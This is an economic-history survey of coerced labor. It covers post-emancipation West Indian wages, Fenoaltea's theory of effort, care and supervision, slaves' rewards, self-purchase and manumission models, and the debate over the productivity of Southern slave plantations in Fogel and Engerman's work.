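When slavery ended in the British West Indies in 1838, many former slaves left the sugar plantations to farm small plots. The planters controlled the legislatures, courts and police, and used them to make this harder. They evicted tenants who didn't work long enough at harvest, kept public land off the market, taxed small farms heavily and had squatters jailed.

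By 1913 the price of sugar had fallen by three-quarters, but wages had not fallen with it. Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2015), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, explain this with data from 14 colonies. Cheap sugar reduced the demand for labor, which lowered wages. But it also ruined planters in some colonies, who then lost the power to keep people off the land.

Hurricanes destroyed the plantations in the Virgin Islands, and sugar was too cheap to justify rebuilding them. In Barbados, by contrast, planters went on growing sugar on all the available land. Within 20 years, the ratio of Virgin Islands wages to Barbadian wages had risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level. The yearly imprisonment rate in the Virgin Islands fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to Barbados, a large change when the usual rate was about 2 percent.

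Dippel and colleagues measure the planters' power in all 14 colonies by sugar's share of exports. They estimate that the fall in the sugar price alone lowered wages by 0.24 on a logarithmic scale, or about 21 percent. In colonies that stopped exporting sugar, the planters' decline raised wages by 0.44 on the same scale, so the two effects together left wages about 22 percent higher than at the start. The imprisonment rate in these colonies fell by an amount equal to about half the average rate. The estimates hardly change when they use only the part of sugar's decline predicted by hurricanes and the land's suitability for sugar.

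Imprisonment is a rough measure of coercion because it includes ordinary crime and misses evictions, taxes and land restrictions. The collapse of sugar also left abandoned estates that people could farm. This alternative would have raised wages even if planters had tried as hard as ever to stop them. The West Indian evidence therefore shows the value of alternatives more clearly than it shows how much of the wage increase came from a decline in force.

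## Supervision, and work that needs effort or care

The models so far treat work as varying only in amount, but a worker can dig fast and still carelessly cut through the roots of a vine. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, separates effort, meaning physical exertion, from care, and argues that pain increases effort but makes workers less careful. He uses this to explain why some slaveholders relied on the whip while others paid their slaves, trusted them with money and eventually freed them.

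### What pain does to effort and care

Pain makes people anxious, and it makes them hate whoever inflicts it. Fenoaltea thinks that both reactions lead to careless work.

Fenoaltea takes the point about anxiety from psychology. Fear and anger put the body on alert, which helps with physical work but not with mental work. He gives the example of free workers at the Watertown Arsenal, a United States Army factory, around 1910. Managers had brought in new methods, and the machine-shop foreman complained that the more often they punished men for mistakes, the more "terror-stricken" the men became. The men doubted that they could read the drawings correctly, which made the foreman's job harder. Fenoaltea also quotes a claim that at most a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles, but this example is weaker. The figure seems to go back to the American army historian S.L.A. Marshall,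 and later historians have found no data behind it.

Hatred matters most when the worker handles something valuable. A resentful man with a spade can do little harm beyond digging slowly, but with a pruning knife he needs only minutes to ruin a vine that took years to grow. Fenoaltea proposes as a general rule that the balance between effort and care depends on the land and capital a person works with.

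Care is also harder to monitor than effort. A driver at the edge of a field can see who has stopped hoeing, but a bad cut on a vine may not show until the next year, when nobody remembers who made it. To punish carelessness accurately, the employer would have to pay a second person as skilled as the worker to stand beside him and watch.

Nearly every job needs both effort and care, so Fenoaltea classifies jobs by how easily one makes up for the other. In effort-intensive work, a little more effort makes up for a large loss of care, while in care-intensive work even a lot more effort makes up for only a small loss. Suppose, for example, that output equals effort to the power *s* times care to the power 1 − *s*, and that whipping raises effort by half and cuts care by half. If *s* is 0.8, output rises by 20 percent. If *s* is 0.3, output falls by 30 percent. Whipping breaks even when *s* is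 about 0.63, not counting what the employer pays someone to do it.

### Predictions about punishment, reward and release

The cost of supervision depends partly on the type of work, but also on whether people work close together and how quickly the result shows. Combining the two variables gives four cases:

| | Cheap to supervise | Costly to supervise |
|---|---|---|
| **Effort-intensive** | Frequent punishment, few rewards, almost no releases | Punishment or reward based on a quantity that someone can count later, few releases |
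| **Care-intensive** | Milder punishment, regular rewards, some releases | Little punishment, large rewards, frequent releases |

The prediction about release comes from what a slave could pay for his freedom. Suppose a field slave under the whip brings his owner $60 a year after the cost of his keep, but would have only $40 a year to spare if he worked for himself, so he can't offer a price the owner would accept. A slave goldsmith might bring in $40 under threat but have $70 to spare as a free man, so he and his owner would both gain if the owner let him buy his freedom.

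The economist John Moes had argued that slaves in general could outbid their owners in this way. Fenoaltea limited the argument to careful work. He checked the two plantation owners Moes had cited as examples and found that they were the same man, John McDonogh of Louisiana, who ran a brickyard and a construction business with skilled slaves. McDonogh was also a poor example of a profit-seeker, since he refused $5,000 for a slave who was buying his own freedom for $600.

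Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci tested the prediction about supervision in *Slavery and Information* (2013). In both Rome and the Atlantic world, slaves were more likely to gain their freedom if they did work that their masters found hard to judge.

### Mines, galleys, sugar and cotton

Mining fits the theory well. Roman mines used large numbers of slaves, and ancient writers described their terrible conditions. At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced workers in the late colonial period carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. Slave miners in the Chocó region of Colombia seem to be an exception, because many gained their freedom, but Fenoaltea replies that they were separating gold from river deposits, which takes more care than strength.

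Galley rowing suited forced labor less well than its reputation suggests. Rowing took exertion, but Fenoaltea notes that the technically better arrangement of oars needed skilled rowers. Commanders also wanted crews who could fight, and arming rowers who hated them was risky. Where states did use convicts, few survived their terms. A state that held a man for only a few years had little reason to protect his long-term health.

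On sugar plantations, even owners who wanted to give up the whip found it difficult. The Society for the Propagation of the Gospel, an Anglican missionary body, owned the Codrington plantations in Barbados and tried to turn them into model estates based on mutual affection. It failed, and in 1827 drivers there were still whipping men and women in the fields. Fenoaltea contrasts this with Robert Owen, who banned the beating of children in his British textile mills and made high profits every year. The comparison is suggestive, but Owen's workers could leave, so his success may be better evidence about free labor than about textiles.

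Cotton workers used little property that they could easily damage. Fenoaltea estimates that American slaves in 1860 each worked with about $600 of land, buildings, tools and animals, most of it land that was hard to damage. They could maliciously damage only about $200 of this property, an eighth of the price of a prime field hand. This helps explain how planters could drive cotton workers in gangs without losing much to damage done out of resentment.

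### Vineyards, workshops and households

A Roman vineyard was much easier to ruin. Planting and preparing one *iugerum*, about a quarter of a hectare, cost roughly 2,000 sesterces, which was also the price of an ordinary slave. One worker could look after five *iugera*, so he was responsible for vines that had cost five times his own price. Even divided among the worker and four dependents, that is the full price of an ordinary slave per person, compared with the eighth in the cotton fields.

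Columella, a Roman landowner who wrote about farming in the first century, gave the kind of advice Fenoaltea would expect. He disliked using chain gangs, wanted overseers who could manage without cruelty, and recommended sending slaves to the infirmary even if they were pretending to be ill. Fenoaltea also suggests that owners hired outside gangs to dig the trenches for new vines. Digging is effort-intensive, but an owner who drove his own slaves to do it would have lost the good will he needed from them when they went back to pruning.

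Yet Columella also wrote that chained slaves did most of the work in vineyards, because it needed quick minds and dishonest men usually had them. This is a problem for Fenoaltea's argument, since owners were using force for work that needed care. Perhaps a skilled overseer could watch a chained gang closely because vineyards were compact. But if so, easy supervision can outweigh the need for good will, and we can't predict how an owner will treat people from the type of work alone.

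The evidence from workshops is clearer. In Maryland and Virginia, ironworks that used slaves seem to have preferred incentive payments to whipping, while mines did not. Household slaves in Rome could win their freedom by loyal service, and owners often required them to keep serving afterward. Clerical slaves could expect freedom too. An inscription from Ostia, the port of Rome, lists the town's slaves and freedmen. Freedmen had two names and slaves had one, and the carver left a space after each slave's name for the second name he would gain when freed.

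These people still had reason to be afraid. Some American owners punished slaves by renting them to mines, and this could happen even to a worker who normally received rewards.

### Skilled slaves in Greece and Rome

Greeks and Romans gave slaves much of the work that needed care, which is strange if free workers are better suited to it. *Slavery and Athens' economic efflorescence* (Porter 2019) reports that many historians now think slaves made up about a third of Athens' population. Slaves ground grain in mills, but they and former slaves also managed estates and helped run banks. Porter finds no freeborn managers in the surviving sources on rich Athenian households. Classics for All, a charity that reviews books on the ancient world, reports that most slaves in the classical period were women in domestic service, and that slaves probably produced most of its technical innovations.

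Rewards partly explain this. Temin (2001), in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, argues that frequent release gave Roman slaves a reason to cooperate and to behave much like free workers. Owners in the United States freed about 0.06 percent of slaves a year in the 1850s. An estimate for Rome in the first century BC, based on a tax on releases, implies a rate several times higher, but Fenoaltea concedes that such calculations are probably worthless. He gives more weight to passing remarks in ancient literature, such as Cicero's reference to six years as the normal length of captivity.

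But rewards explain only how owners got careful work out of slaves, not why they used slaves instead of hiring free people, who also respond to rewards. In *The comparative economics of slavery in the Greco-Roman world* (2008), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that the success of slavery depends on a society's values and what it requires of its free population, as well as on the type of work and the incentives. If free men are away at war or busy with politics, an employer may not be able to hire them for any kind of work. Scheidel's explanation therefore includes the supply of free labor, which a theory based only on effort, care and supervision leaves out.

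In Athens, for example, citizens would work for wages for a short time, but they looked down on permanent service under another person. Porter retells a story by the Greek writer Xenophon in which Socrates advises Eutherus, a citizen short of money, to become an estate manager. Eutherus answers that he would find it hard to make himself like a slave. The work required care and was probably decently paid, but a citizen felt that he would lose his standing by doing it.

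Slaves were also cheap. Observatorio Económico's *La economía de la esclavitud grecorromana*, which summarizes a 2025 article that Scheidel co-wrote, gives the price of an unskilled slave in classical Athens as only about 150 days of an unskilled laborer's wages. An owner who spent half a free worker's wage on a slave's food and rewards, and got the same work in return, would recover that price in 300 working days. At such prices, an owner could reward slaves generously and still prefer them to free workers.

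Fenoaltea gives two further reasons. Free people disliked domestic service, so households had trouble hiring them. Roman law also made it difficult to do business through an outsider, so rich men used their slaves as agents. An owner who freed his agent could lose this legal advantage, so Fenoaltea expects agents to stay enslaved longer than other slaves whom owners managed with rewards. This makes sense, but it is an exception to the prediction that the most trusted slaves go free soonest.

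### What nobody measures, and what workers avoid learning

Even workers who bear no ill will can become careless if they are rewarded or punished only for the part of a job that someone can measure, as the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991. Suppose a picker has to fill a basket and protect the plants from damage, and an hour spent on either task is equally tiring. If only the basket counts, the picker will spend every hour filling it. To get both, the employer has to make an extra hour of either task equally worthwhile to the picker. But if nobody can measure the damage, an hour spent preventing it earns nothing, so an extra hour of picking must earn nothing either. When the plants are valuable enough, the employer does best to pay a flat wage and trust the picker to divide the time sensibly.

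A flat wage works only if people will do a reasonable amount without further incentives. Many free employees will, but coerced workers have much less reason to, so an employer who stops weighing berry pickers' baskets may get few berries and damaged plants. He then has to accept the damage, hire inspectors or give the workers a stake in the result. This adds to Fenoaltea's argument, because threats distort careful work even when the worker is calm and bears no grudge.

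In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coerced workers also have reason to avoid learning skills that are useful only to their present employer. Suppose such a skill led the employer in the earlier example to demand success nine times in ten instead of half as often. He would buy another 2.5 units of force, and learning the skill would leave the worker 2.5 worse off.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as a possible reason for the pattern Fenoaltea describes. Coercion would be rare in work that takes special skill because coerced workers don't acquire the skill. An owner can order a slave to learn a trade, but he can't easily tell a slow learner from a reluctant one. The prospect of release gives a slave more reason to learn a trade like pottery, since he could sell pots to anyone once freed. It adds less reason to learn one owner's accounts, because that knowledge is less useful elsewhere.

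### Sabotage and deliberate slowness

Some coerced workers damage things on purpose. The journalist Frederick Law Olmsted, who toured the American slave states in the 1850s, saw tools in Virginia so heavy and clumsy that he thought they added at least a tenth to the labor. Owners told him slaves would soon break anything lighter. They also said they kept mules because horses couldn't survive the way slaves treated them.

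This is secondhand testimony from slaveholders, who had their own reasons for calling slaves careless. Farmers in the South kept using mules long after emancipation, so the animals' toughness was probably another reason for choosing them. Even if the owners were right about the tools, they could not have known how much of the breakage was deliberate, because slaves who broke tools on purpose were safest if it looked like an accident.

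The intent is clearer in the testimony of prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp, who assembled V-2 rockets for Nazi Germany. Survivors described making bad welds and loose connections on purpose. The SS hanged suspected saboteurs in front of other prisoners. It is hard to tell how many rockets failed because of sabotage, since the design was unreliable and production was rushed.

Slow work is harder to explain under Fenoaltea's theory, which assumes that effort is easy to see. One Virginia landowner told Olmsted that his slaves never did half a fair day's work and that nobody could make them use their full strength. A supervisor can see that people are working, but not how fast they could work. Only the workers know that, and if they all keep to the same easy pace, he has nobody to compare them with. Planters could overcome this problem more easily in field gangs, where a driver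 set the pace, than on a mixed farm where people worked at scattered jobs.

### What would refute the theory

Fenoaltea's theory is hard to refute if we decide which jobs need care only after seeing how employers treated the workers. The Colombian gold miners could be an example. Sailors in the old navies are another difficult case, because captains flogged them even though sailing a warship took skill. Fenoaltea points out that the sailors could not escape and that everyone on board depended on each man's willingness to face danger. Both points are reasonable, but neither concerns the balance between effort and care.

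A fair test needs a measure of how much care the work requires that doesn't depend on how the workers were treated. Two possible measures are the value of what a worker could ruin and the fertility of the soil. *Choice of slavery institutions in Ancient Greece* (2023) links the need for care to soil fertility, and uses this to help explain why Sparta treated its helots, who farmed their own conquered homeland, more harshly than Athens treated its imported slaves. But the model also includes the risk of revolt or escape and the cost of guarding, and we can't tell from only two cities which factor made the difference.

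Better evidence would come from one owner who moved people between hauling and careful work, with the same guards and the same chance of escape. The theory would fail if, over many years, the careful workers were punished as much and rewarded as little as the haulers, but still did the job as well and as profitably as workers whom other owners rewarded. A few cruel owners would not refute it, since they might be losing money.

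A fall in the cost of inspection could show which part of the theory matters more. If an employer had avoided punishment only because he couldn't tell who deserved it, he should punish more once he can check careful work cheaply and immediately. If the obstacle was anxiety and ill will, cheaper inspection would change little, because frightened workers would still make mistakes, even if he found them sooner.

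## Rewards given to coerced workers

Many owners who used the whip also paid their slaves. An owner can use threats to enforce only as much work as he knows a person can do. Suppose an enslaved shoemaker could make ten pairs a week, but his owner is sure of only seven and punishes him if he makes fewer. If each pair is worth $1 to the owner, he can offer 40 cents for every pair after the seventh, whereas a free shoemaker would expect pay for all ten. The slave makes three more pairs, and the owner gains $1.80.

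Barzel regards payments to slaves as another way of policing them. If supervision cost nothing, an owner would have no reason to give slaves more than their keep.

Once an owner sees how much a slave can produce, he may be tempted to make that amount the new quota. The slave would then get nothing for the extra work, and the other slaves would hide how much they could do. Owners who wanted the extra work had to keep some terms fixed, such as the size of a day's work or the price of a person's freedom.

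### Tasks and gardens

On the coast of South Carolina and Georgia, planters used the task system, which gave slaves a set assignment each day and let them use the remaining time as they chose. Morgan (1983), in *The Ownership of Property by Slaves in the Mid-Nineteenth-Century Low Country*, contrasts this with the gang system on most other plantations in the English-speaking Americas, where a driver kept a group working all day. A field task usually covered a quarter of an acre, a square 105 feet on each side. According to the National Park Service, a day's indoor task on one Sea Island cotton plantation was to gin 20 to 30 pounds of cotton or make three barrels.

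Workers who were given a set task gained free time by finishing early. Olmsted, whom Barzel quotes, wrote that the more industrious often finished by two in the afternoon. The owner could inspect a finished plot instead of paying someone to watch all day. On one rice plantation, Olmsted saw women burning off weeds who were working by the day under a driver, because rain had made the usual tasks too uneven. They had covered no more than a quarter of the ground that task workers usually did. The owner called them lazy, though the wet ground must explain some of the difference.

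Barzel also explains why planters gave the same task to people of different strength. If planters had fitted each task to the person, everyone would have had a reason to seem weak. A uniform, customary task removed that reason, but a weak slave might work himself to exhaustion trying to complete it. Planters reduced the problem by grading people from "quarter-hands" to "full hands." On one plantation, the driver could excuse a gang from finishing a task that proved too hard, but he could not extend the task.

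The task system did not spread far. South Carolina Public Radio's *"S" is for Slave Labor* (2018) reports that fifty miles inland, the choice between task and gang labor depended largely on the size of the estate, since small farmers usually couldn't afford to use tasks. Farther inland, gang labor prevailed.

Slaves spent much of the time they gained on their own gardens. They ate the produce or sold it, and on the Sea Island plantation they sold it through the owner. This gave them a better diet and some money, and the owner cheaper workers. Cole finds in *Capitalism and Freedom* that some Louisiana masters provided plots instead of food and clothing, so slaves there had to spend part of their "free" time producing these themselves. Trinkley accordingly writes in *Brutal Work Regimen* that the hours after a task were "theoretically" the slaves' own, and Pruneau (1997) titled a study of the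 rice plantations *All the time is work time*.

Owners also tried to influence what slaves bought. They objected to whiskey but not to extra food, which made people stronger. Barzel cites a manager who sold flour to slaves for less than he had paid, so that they would buy it instead of liquor.

### Overwork pay and self-hire

Many factories rented slaves, paying the owner for the ordinary working day and the slave for any extra hours. Bodenhorn (2010), in *Manumission in Nineteenth Century Virginia*, reports that the Maryland Chemical Works in Baltimore paid slaves 50 cents a week, plus 25 cents a day for working late at night or on Sunday.

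Some slaves earned much more. Moes (1960), in *The Economics of Slavery in the Ante Bellum South*, cites a tobacco manufacturer who said that almost all the slaves in his plant made at least $5 a month for themselves, and some as much as $28. Emanuel Quivers, a foreman at the Tredegar Iron Works in Richmond, earned $1.25 a day and within four years had bought himself, his wife and their four children. Quivers was exceptional, and the manufacturer had reason to make his plant sound generous, but these sums made freedom a realistic goal for some workers.

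Self-hire went further than other rewards by letting a slave keep everything he earned above a fixed fee to his owner. The slave, typically an artisan whom nobody could supervise on the job, found his own customers. Because the fee was fixed, he had the same reason to work an extra hour as a free artisan did. The owner got a steady income and didn't have to supervise, feed or house him. White laborers resented the competition and persuaded legislatures to ban the practice, but it continued. One owner let a slave go to California to mine gold, and the man soon sent back $1,500 for his freedom.

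Barzel asks why slaves who owed their owners a fee didn't all buy their freedom outright. He suggests that free black people had a precarious legal status and lost a master's protection, and that owners could collect the fee more easily from people they still owned.

### Peculium and purchase by installments

Roman slaves could manage a *peculium*, a fund of money or goods that legally belonged to their owner. A slave might run a shop with it, and the fund could include other slaves. If the business failed, creditors could generally claim no more from the owner than the peculium was worth. The owner could therefore profit from a business he didn't run, without risking the rest of his fortune. The slave lived better and could save to buy his freedom. Moes adds that other slaves gained their freedom "on credit" and paid for it afterward with their services.

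In Cuba and other Spanish colonies, slaves could buy their freedom in installments under a custom called *coartación*. The slave made a down payment on an agreed price, which the owner could not then raise. Brazilian slaves made similar agreements, but these needed the owner's consent until an 1871 law gave slaves the right to keep savings and buy their freedom. In Spanish Louisiana, Cole reports, a slave whose owner refused could sue. Each side then named an assessor, the court named another, and the slave went free after paying the assessed value. The court had to help set the price in about one case in seven.

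Barzel points out that a slave who hopes to buy his freedom has a reason to look worthless, since that lowers his price. Fixing the price early removes this reason. Olmsted heard about a clever man who should have earned $150 a year for the estate that owned him, but who brought in only $18 and cost $45 in medical bills. The executor finally offered him his freedom for about $400, and he soon paid it by doing overwork in a tobacco factory and with some help from his brother. Once the price was settled, he had nothing to gain by seeming sick or lazy.

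### When to free a slave

Manumission is the release of a slave by the owner, often in return for payment or service. The economist Ronald Findlay published a formal model of it in 1975. As Bodenhorn describes the model, the owner gets effort through a mixture of force and pay. The slave saves part of the pay and buys his freedom once his savings make up for the income the owner will lose. The model links the share of his life that a slave spends in slavery to his productivity and the cost of monitoring him.

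The owner must choose between more output now and more years of service. Suppose a skilled slave has 20 working years left and, under threat, earns his owner $40 a year after the cost of his keep. He will work harder if he expects to go free, and harder still if the date is near. The table gives invented figures for his yearly surplus and for the total present value to the owner of the surpluses up to his release.

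| Release after | Yearly surplus | Value at 5% interest | Value at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $80 | $346 | $303 |
| 10 years | $70 | $541 | $430 |
| 15 years | $55 | $571 | $418 |
| Never | $40 | $498 | $341 |

At an interest rate of 10 percent, the owner does best by promising freedom after ten years, which is worth 26 percent more to him than keeping the slave for life. At 5 percent, he does better to wait 15 years. A higher interest rate makes distant future income worth less today, so he gives up less by freeing the slave early.

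The table assumes that the owner takes the whole surplus each year. He would do just as well letting the slave keep $25 of it, as long as the slave saved it all at the same interest rate and handed it over on release. The owner loses only what the slave spends. A high interest rate also helps a slave who is saving, because his money grows faster and the years he has left to buy back are worth less. But a slave who cares little about the distant future will not work much harder for freedom in 15 years.

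The owner and the slave can both gain compared with slavery for life, though the slave may work extremely hard until his release. Moes thinks that a slave with hope of freedom might well work harder than a free person usually does. Bodenhorn criticizes Findlay's model for examining the owner's choices closely but leaving the slave to decide only how much to save.

Such a promise also has to be believable. After ten years, the slave in the example could still bring in $40 a year for another ten, income worth $246 at 10 percent interest to an owner who breaks his word. In Maryland, an owner could make a binding agreement to free someone after a set number of years, and a special court heard disputes. A slave whose owner refused to bargain could turn to a manumission broker, who bought him, recorded his release date in a deed, and worked him hard until then. Courts elsewhere sometimes protected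 such bargains. In 1845, North Carolina's supreme court let slaves keep the profits from cotton they had grown on their own plots, although their owner had died and his heirs wanted the money.

### When the slave knows more than the owner

Findlay's model is mainly about when owners free people. Dari-Mattiacci's 2013 model helps explain whom they free. An owner has to offer rewards when a slave knows things about the work that the owner can't find out.

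A slave who runs a shop in another town might take in $10 on a good day and $4 on a poor one, with the two equally common. The owner never knows which kind of day it was, so on a good day the slave can hand over $4 and hide the other $6. If hidden money is worth only half as much to him because he can't spend it openly, a reward of $3 for each good day he reports is just enough to keep him honest. The owner then receives an average of $5.50 a day instead of $4, and the slave gets an average information rent of $1.50.

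The owner could instead beat him after every poor day, but a man who handles money far from home can run away with it. If he could do as well by running away as he does with $1.50 a day, the owner would have to pay him extra to make up for any beating, as in Chwe's model. A field hand has no such advantage, because the owner can see how many rows he has hoed.

An owner can promise a slave freedom instead of cash. The promise costs the owner nothing until the day of release, and it gives the slave a reason to be honest until then. This fits Dari-Mattiacci's finding that owners more often freed slaves whose work they found hard to judge.

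### How many gained their freedom, and who they were

Bodenhorn puts a Virginia slave's chance of manumission at about 10% in the 1790s and 2% in the 1850s. Louisiana had no annual censuses, so Cole compares manumissions with slave sales. His counts for New Orleans give about 8 manumissions per 100 sales before the United States took over from Spain in 1803–4, and 1.5 per 100 from then to 1820. In the countryside the ratio fell from about 5 to 2. The ratio fell mostly because sales soared. Cole describes a sharp drop in manumissions, but his records contain roughly 80 a year both before and after the takeover.

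Only a minority of manumitted people paid for their own freedom. Self-purchase accounted for about 10 percent of manumission papers in one Virginia study and 23 percent of manumissions in Spanish New Orleans. Relatives often bought enslaved people's freedom too. In rural Louisiana under American rule, purchases by other people made up a quarter of all manumissions, three times the share of self-purchase.

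Bodenhorn studied 745 people freed by Virginia owners and found that taller, male and mixed-race slaves were freed at younger ages. He argues that productive people could earn more and had better prospects outside slavery, so they bargained harder for release. The abstract of the published version, *Manumission in nineteenth-century Virginia*, gives a somewhat different list: mixed-race slaves, slaves in the tobacco-growing Piedmont, and women whose owners were women. It also reports that manumission became much less likely after Nat Turner's slave revolt in 1831, which suggests that fear as well as profit influenced owners' decisions.

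The pattern in Louisiana fits a work incentive less well. Women outnumbered men about two to one among those freed under Spanish rule. Infants were overrepresented among the roughly 2,300 people whose owners freed them without payment, and researchers concluded that 582 of the 2,300 were probably their owners' children. Still, the most common reason owners gave was good service. Bodenhorn acknowledges that family ties may also explain some of the advantage of mixed-race slaves in Virginia.

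### Rewards as a means of control

The historian Kimberly Hanger, whom Cole quotes, called manumission in Spanish New Orleans an effective form of "social control" because it offered freedom to the obedient and denied it to the rebellious. In *Slave Manumissions*, Burin finds the same intention among the 560 slaveholders who had sent 6,000 people to Liberia by 1860. Many had moral doubts about slavery, but they also expected the prospect of freedom to "coax obedience and loyalty" from their slaves. In *Repression of enslaved Americans' protest*, Lawrimore (2023) models rewards and the pursuit of runaways as two ways to prevent escape. The preliminary results suggest that owners could reduce escape attempts by offering enslaved people greater rewards.

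This reading is compatible with the economic models but puts more emphasis on the owner's control over the slave's alternatives. Once a man has a garden, some savings and a family nearby, his owner can punish him without a whip, by taking them away or selling him far away from them. The owner also gives up little by granting such privileges. If two slaves in a hundred eventually go free, he loses two workers, while many of the other 98 may have worked harder in the hope of being freed too.

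Owners could also attach conditions to freedom. Cole found 201 people who would become free only when their owner died, and 69 who had to serve more years first. A Maryland broker could sell anyone who didn't work as agreed. Freed people could also be enslaved again. From 1806, Virginia required newly freed people to leave the state within a year or face sale back into slavery, although officials often ignored the law. In Brazil, until 1871, a former owner could legally revoke a person's freedom for ingratitude.

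The prices slaves paid for their freedom offer some evidence of how much the owner's power mattered. Cole finds that under Spanish rule, when slaves could sue for their freedom, they paid about as much as a buyer would have paid for a similar slave. After the Americans abolished that right, slaves paid 17 to 20 percent more. The evidence is suggestive but thin. One of the two estimates for the American period rests on only 58 manumissions, and when Cole ran the same test on randomly chosen years, a gap of at least 17 percent appeared about 7 percent of the time.

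Few owners sold slaves their freedom, which is puzzling if such sales were profitable. Fenoaltea's explanation that force suited plantation work doesn't account for why manumission was rare even among skilled and household slaves. Moes thought that many owners disapproved of the idea or never saw the opportunity. Cole gives more weight to manumission's effect on other slaveholders, and points out that six states would not have needed to forbid it if owners had no interest in it. An owner might make money by freeing a slave, but a larger free black population made it easier for his neighbors' slaves to escape, as Barzel notes, and weakened the claim that black people could not live in freedom.

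## Output under slavery in the American South

Many historians in the early twentieth century thought that slavery had become unprofitable before the Civil War, and that planters kept it going mainly to control the black population. In 1958 the economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer compared the price of slaves with the income an owner could expect from the cotton they grew and the children they had, and found that slavery was profitable. Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, puts the average return at 6 to 8 percent a year, about the same as other investments. But a good return doesn't show that slaves produced a lot, since buyers would have paid less for people who produced less.

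In *Time on the Cross*, Fogel and Engerman (1974) calculated that Southern farming was about 35 percent more efficient than Northern farming in 1860, and that the larger slave plantations were more efficient still. Economists and historians have argued about the calculation ever since.

### How Fogel and Engerman reached 35 percent

The 35 percent refers to total factor productivity, which is output divided by an index of combined inputs. Fogel and Engerman expressed the South's output, labor, land and capital as percentages of the North's. To calculate the index, they raised labor to the power 0.58, land to the power 0.25 and capital to the power 0.17, then multiplied the results. They first used the 1860 census figures almost unadjusted, then corrected for several differences between the regions.

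| South as a percentage of North | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 112.9 | 102.5 |
| Labor | 120.7 | 93.3 |
| Land | 125.7 | 50.5 |
| Capital | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| All inputs combined | 106.1 | 72.8 |
| **Productivity** | **106.4** | **140.8** |

In the first version, the South was only 6 percent ahead. The corrected version used a lower output figure for the South because Southern livestock weighed less. It also used a lower labor figure because the Southern workforce included more women and children and about a quarter of rural slaves were domestic servants.

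The correction for land mattered most. Fogel and Engerman first measured land in acres, but an acre in the South was on average worth much less than one in the North. When they used market values instead, their estimate of the South's land fell from 126 percent of the North's to 51 percent. David and Temin (1974), in *Slavery: The Progressive Institution?*, calculate that this change alone raised the South's measured productivity by about 26 percent. Without it, the South's corrected productivity lead would have been 12 percent instead of 41. Better data from a sample of farms in the cotton counties then reduced the lead to 35 percent.

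### Gang plantations and small farms

Fogel and Engerman used the same sample to compare farms of different sizes. In the next table, the average Northern farm is set to 100. The Old South means the older states, which sold slaves to other states, and the New South means the states farther west that bought them.

| Slaves on the farm | Old South | New South | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 113 | 109 |
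| 1–15 | 103 | 127 | 118 |
| 16–50 | 125 | 176 | 158 |
| 51 or more | 135 | 155 | 146 |

Farms with a few slaves were only slightly more productive than farms with none. Productivity rose sharply at about 16 slaves, which Fogel and Engerman explained mainly by the gang system. Olmsted watched nearly 200 people hoe cotton in parallel lines in the Mississippi Valley while a driver threatened them with a whip. None of them paused or looked up when Olmsted and others charged past on horseback.

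Fogel and Engerman compared gang work to an assembly line, which a small farm doesn't have enough people to run. They estimated that size itself accounted for about half of the efficiency advantage of slave farms over free Southern farms, but for only a third on plantations with 16 to 50 slaves. They called these results tentative and acknowledged that they had measured labor in years, not hours, so longer or harder work on large plantations would show up as greater efficiency.

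Olmstead and Rhode (2015), in *Were Antebellum Cotton Plantations Factories in the Field?*, reject the comparison with an assembly line. Excluding slaves, land and buildings made up 87 percent of the capital on the largest cotton plantations, and tools and draft animals only 7 percent. Workers did not pass a product from one to the next, and the plantation had something to sell only once a year. Olmstead and Rhode agree, however, that planters regimented work and life far more than Northern farmers did, which let them send everyone who could work into the fields at harvest.

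### One good year, high prices and cheap land

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that Fogel and Engerman had tested only one year. The economic historian Gavin Wright and other critics argued that the cotton crop in the 1860 census was exceptionally large. But Southern output would have to be 26 percent lower in a normal year to erase the South's 35 percent lead. If cotton made up half of that output, a normal crop would have to be less than half the size of the census crop. A good cotton year also helps small cotton farms, so it can't easily explain why plantations did so much better than their neighbors, except to the extent that plantations grew more cotton.

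The price of cotton is a more serious problem. To add cotton to corn and pork, Fogel and Engerman had to value everything in dollars, so their index partly measures revenue. Suppose a Southern worker grows 1,000 pounds of cotton and $50 worth of corn. If the price of cotton rises from 10 to 15 cents a pound, the value of his output rises from $150 to $200. His measured productivity rises by a third relative to that of a Northern farmer, whose climate is too cold for cotton, even though the Southerner works no differently. David and Temin point out that differences in crops distort comparisons within the South in the same way.

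Fogel and Engerman had used national prices for both regions. They replied that the choice of prices made little difference, because an earlier study of farm output in 1840 gave similar results with local prices. David and Temin answered that local prices in that study lower the South's relative output by about 6 percent, and that the correction should be larger for 1860, because better transport had by then raised prices on Midwestern farms. Valuable cotton made planters richer whatever the reason for its value, so they could reasonably ignore this argument. But income from a favorable climate and strong demand is not evidence that force made people produce more.

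Using market prices to measure the quality of land raises a similar difficulty. Land may be cheap because it is infertile, but also because it is far from a port or because buyers can't easily borrow. If Southern land was cheap for these other reasons, Fogel and Engerman understated how much useful land Southern farmers had, and therefore overstated the farmers' efficiency. Their own figures give some reason to suspect this, since farms without slaves were about 15 percent more productive in the New South than in the Old South, a difference that slave labor can't explain. Olmstead and Rhode (2010), in *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development*, likewise find that the average New South worker was producing twice as much as an Old South one by 1840, although planters in both regions relied on slaves.

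Comparisons of farms within the same region are better evidence about plantation labor than the famous 35 percent figure, which compares the South with the North, because they remove the differences in climate and transport between the two. Plantations with 16 to 50 slaves were 27 percent more productive than farms without slaves in the Old South, and 56 percent more productive in the New South. Crops and soil still differed from farm to farm.

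### Longer hours or faster work

David and Temin also corrected for working time. They estimated that the longer Southern growing season allowed about 10 percent more work in a year. Slaves also worked 16 to 22 percent more hours than free Southern farm workers, counting an hour by a woman or child as less than an hour by a man. These two adjustments raise the labor input on slave farms by 28 to 34 percent. Labor has a weight of 0.58 in the index of all inputs, so the index rises by 15 to 18 percent, and the lead of slave farms over Northern farms falls from 40 percent to about 20 percent.

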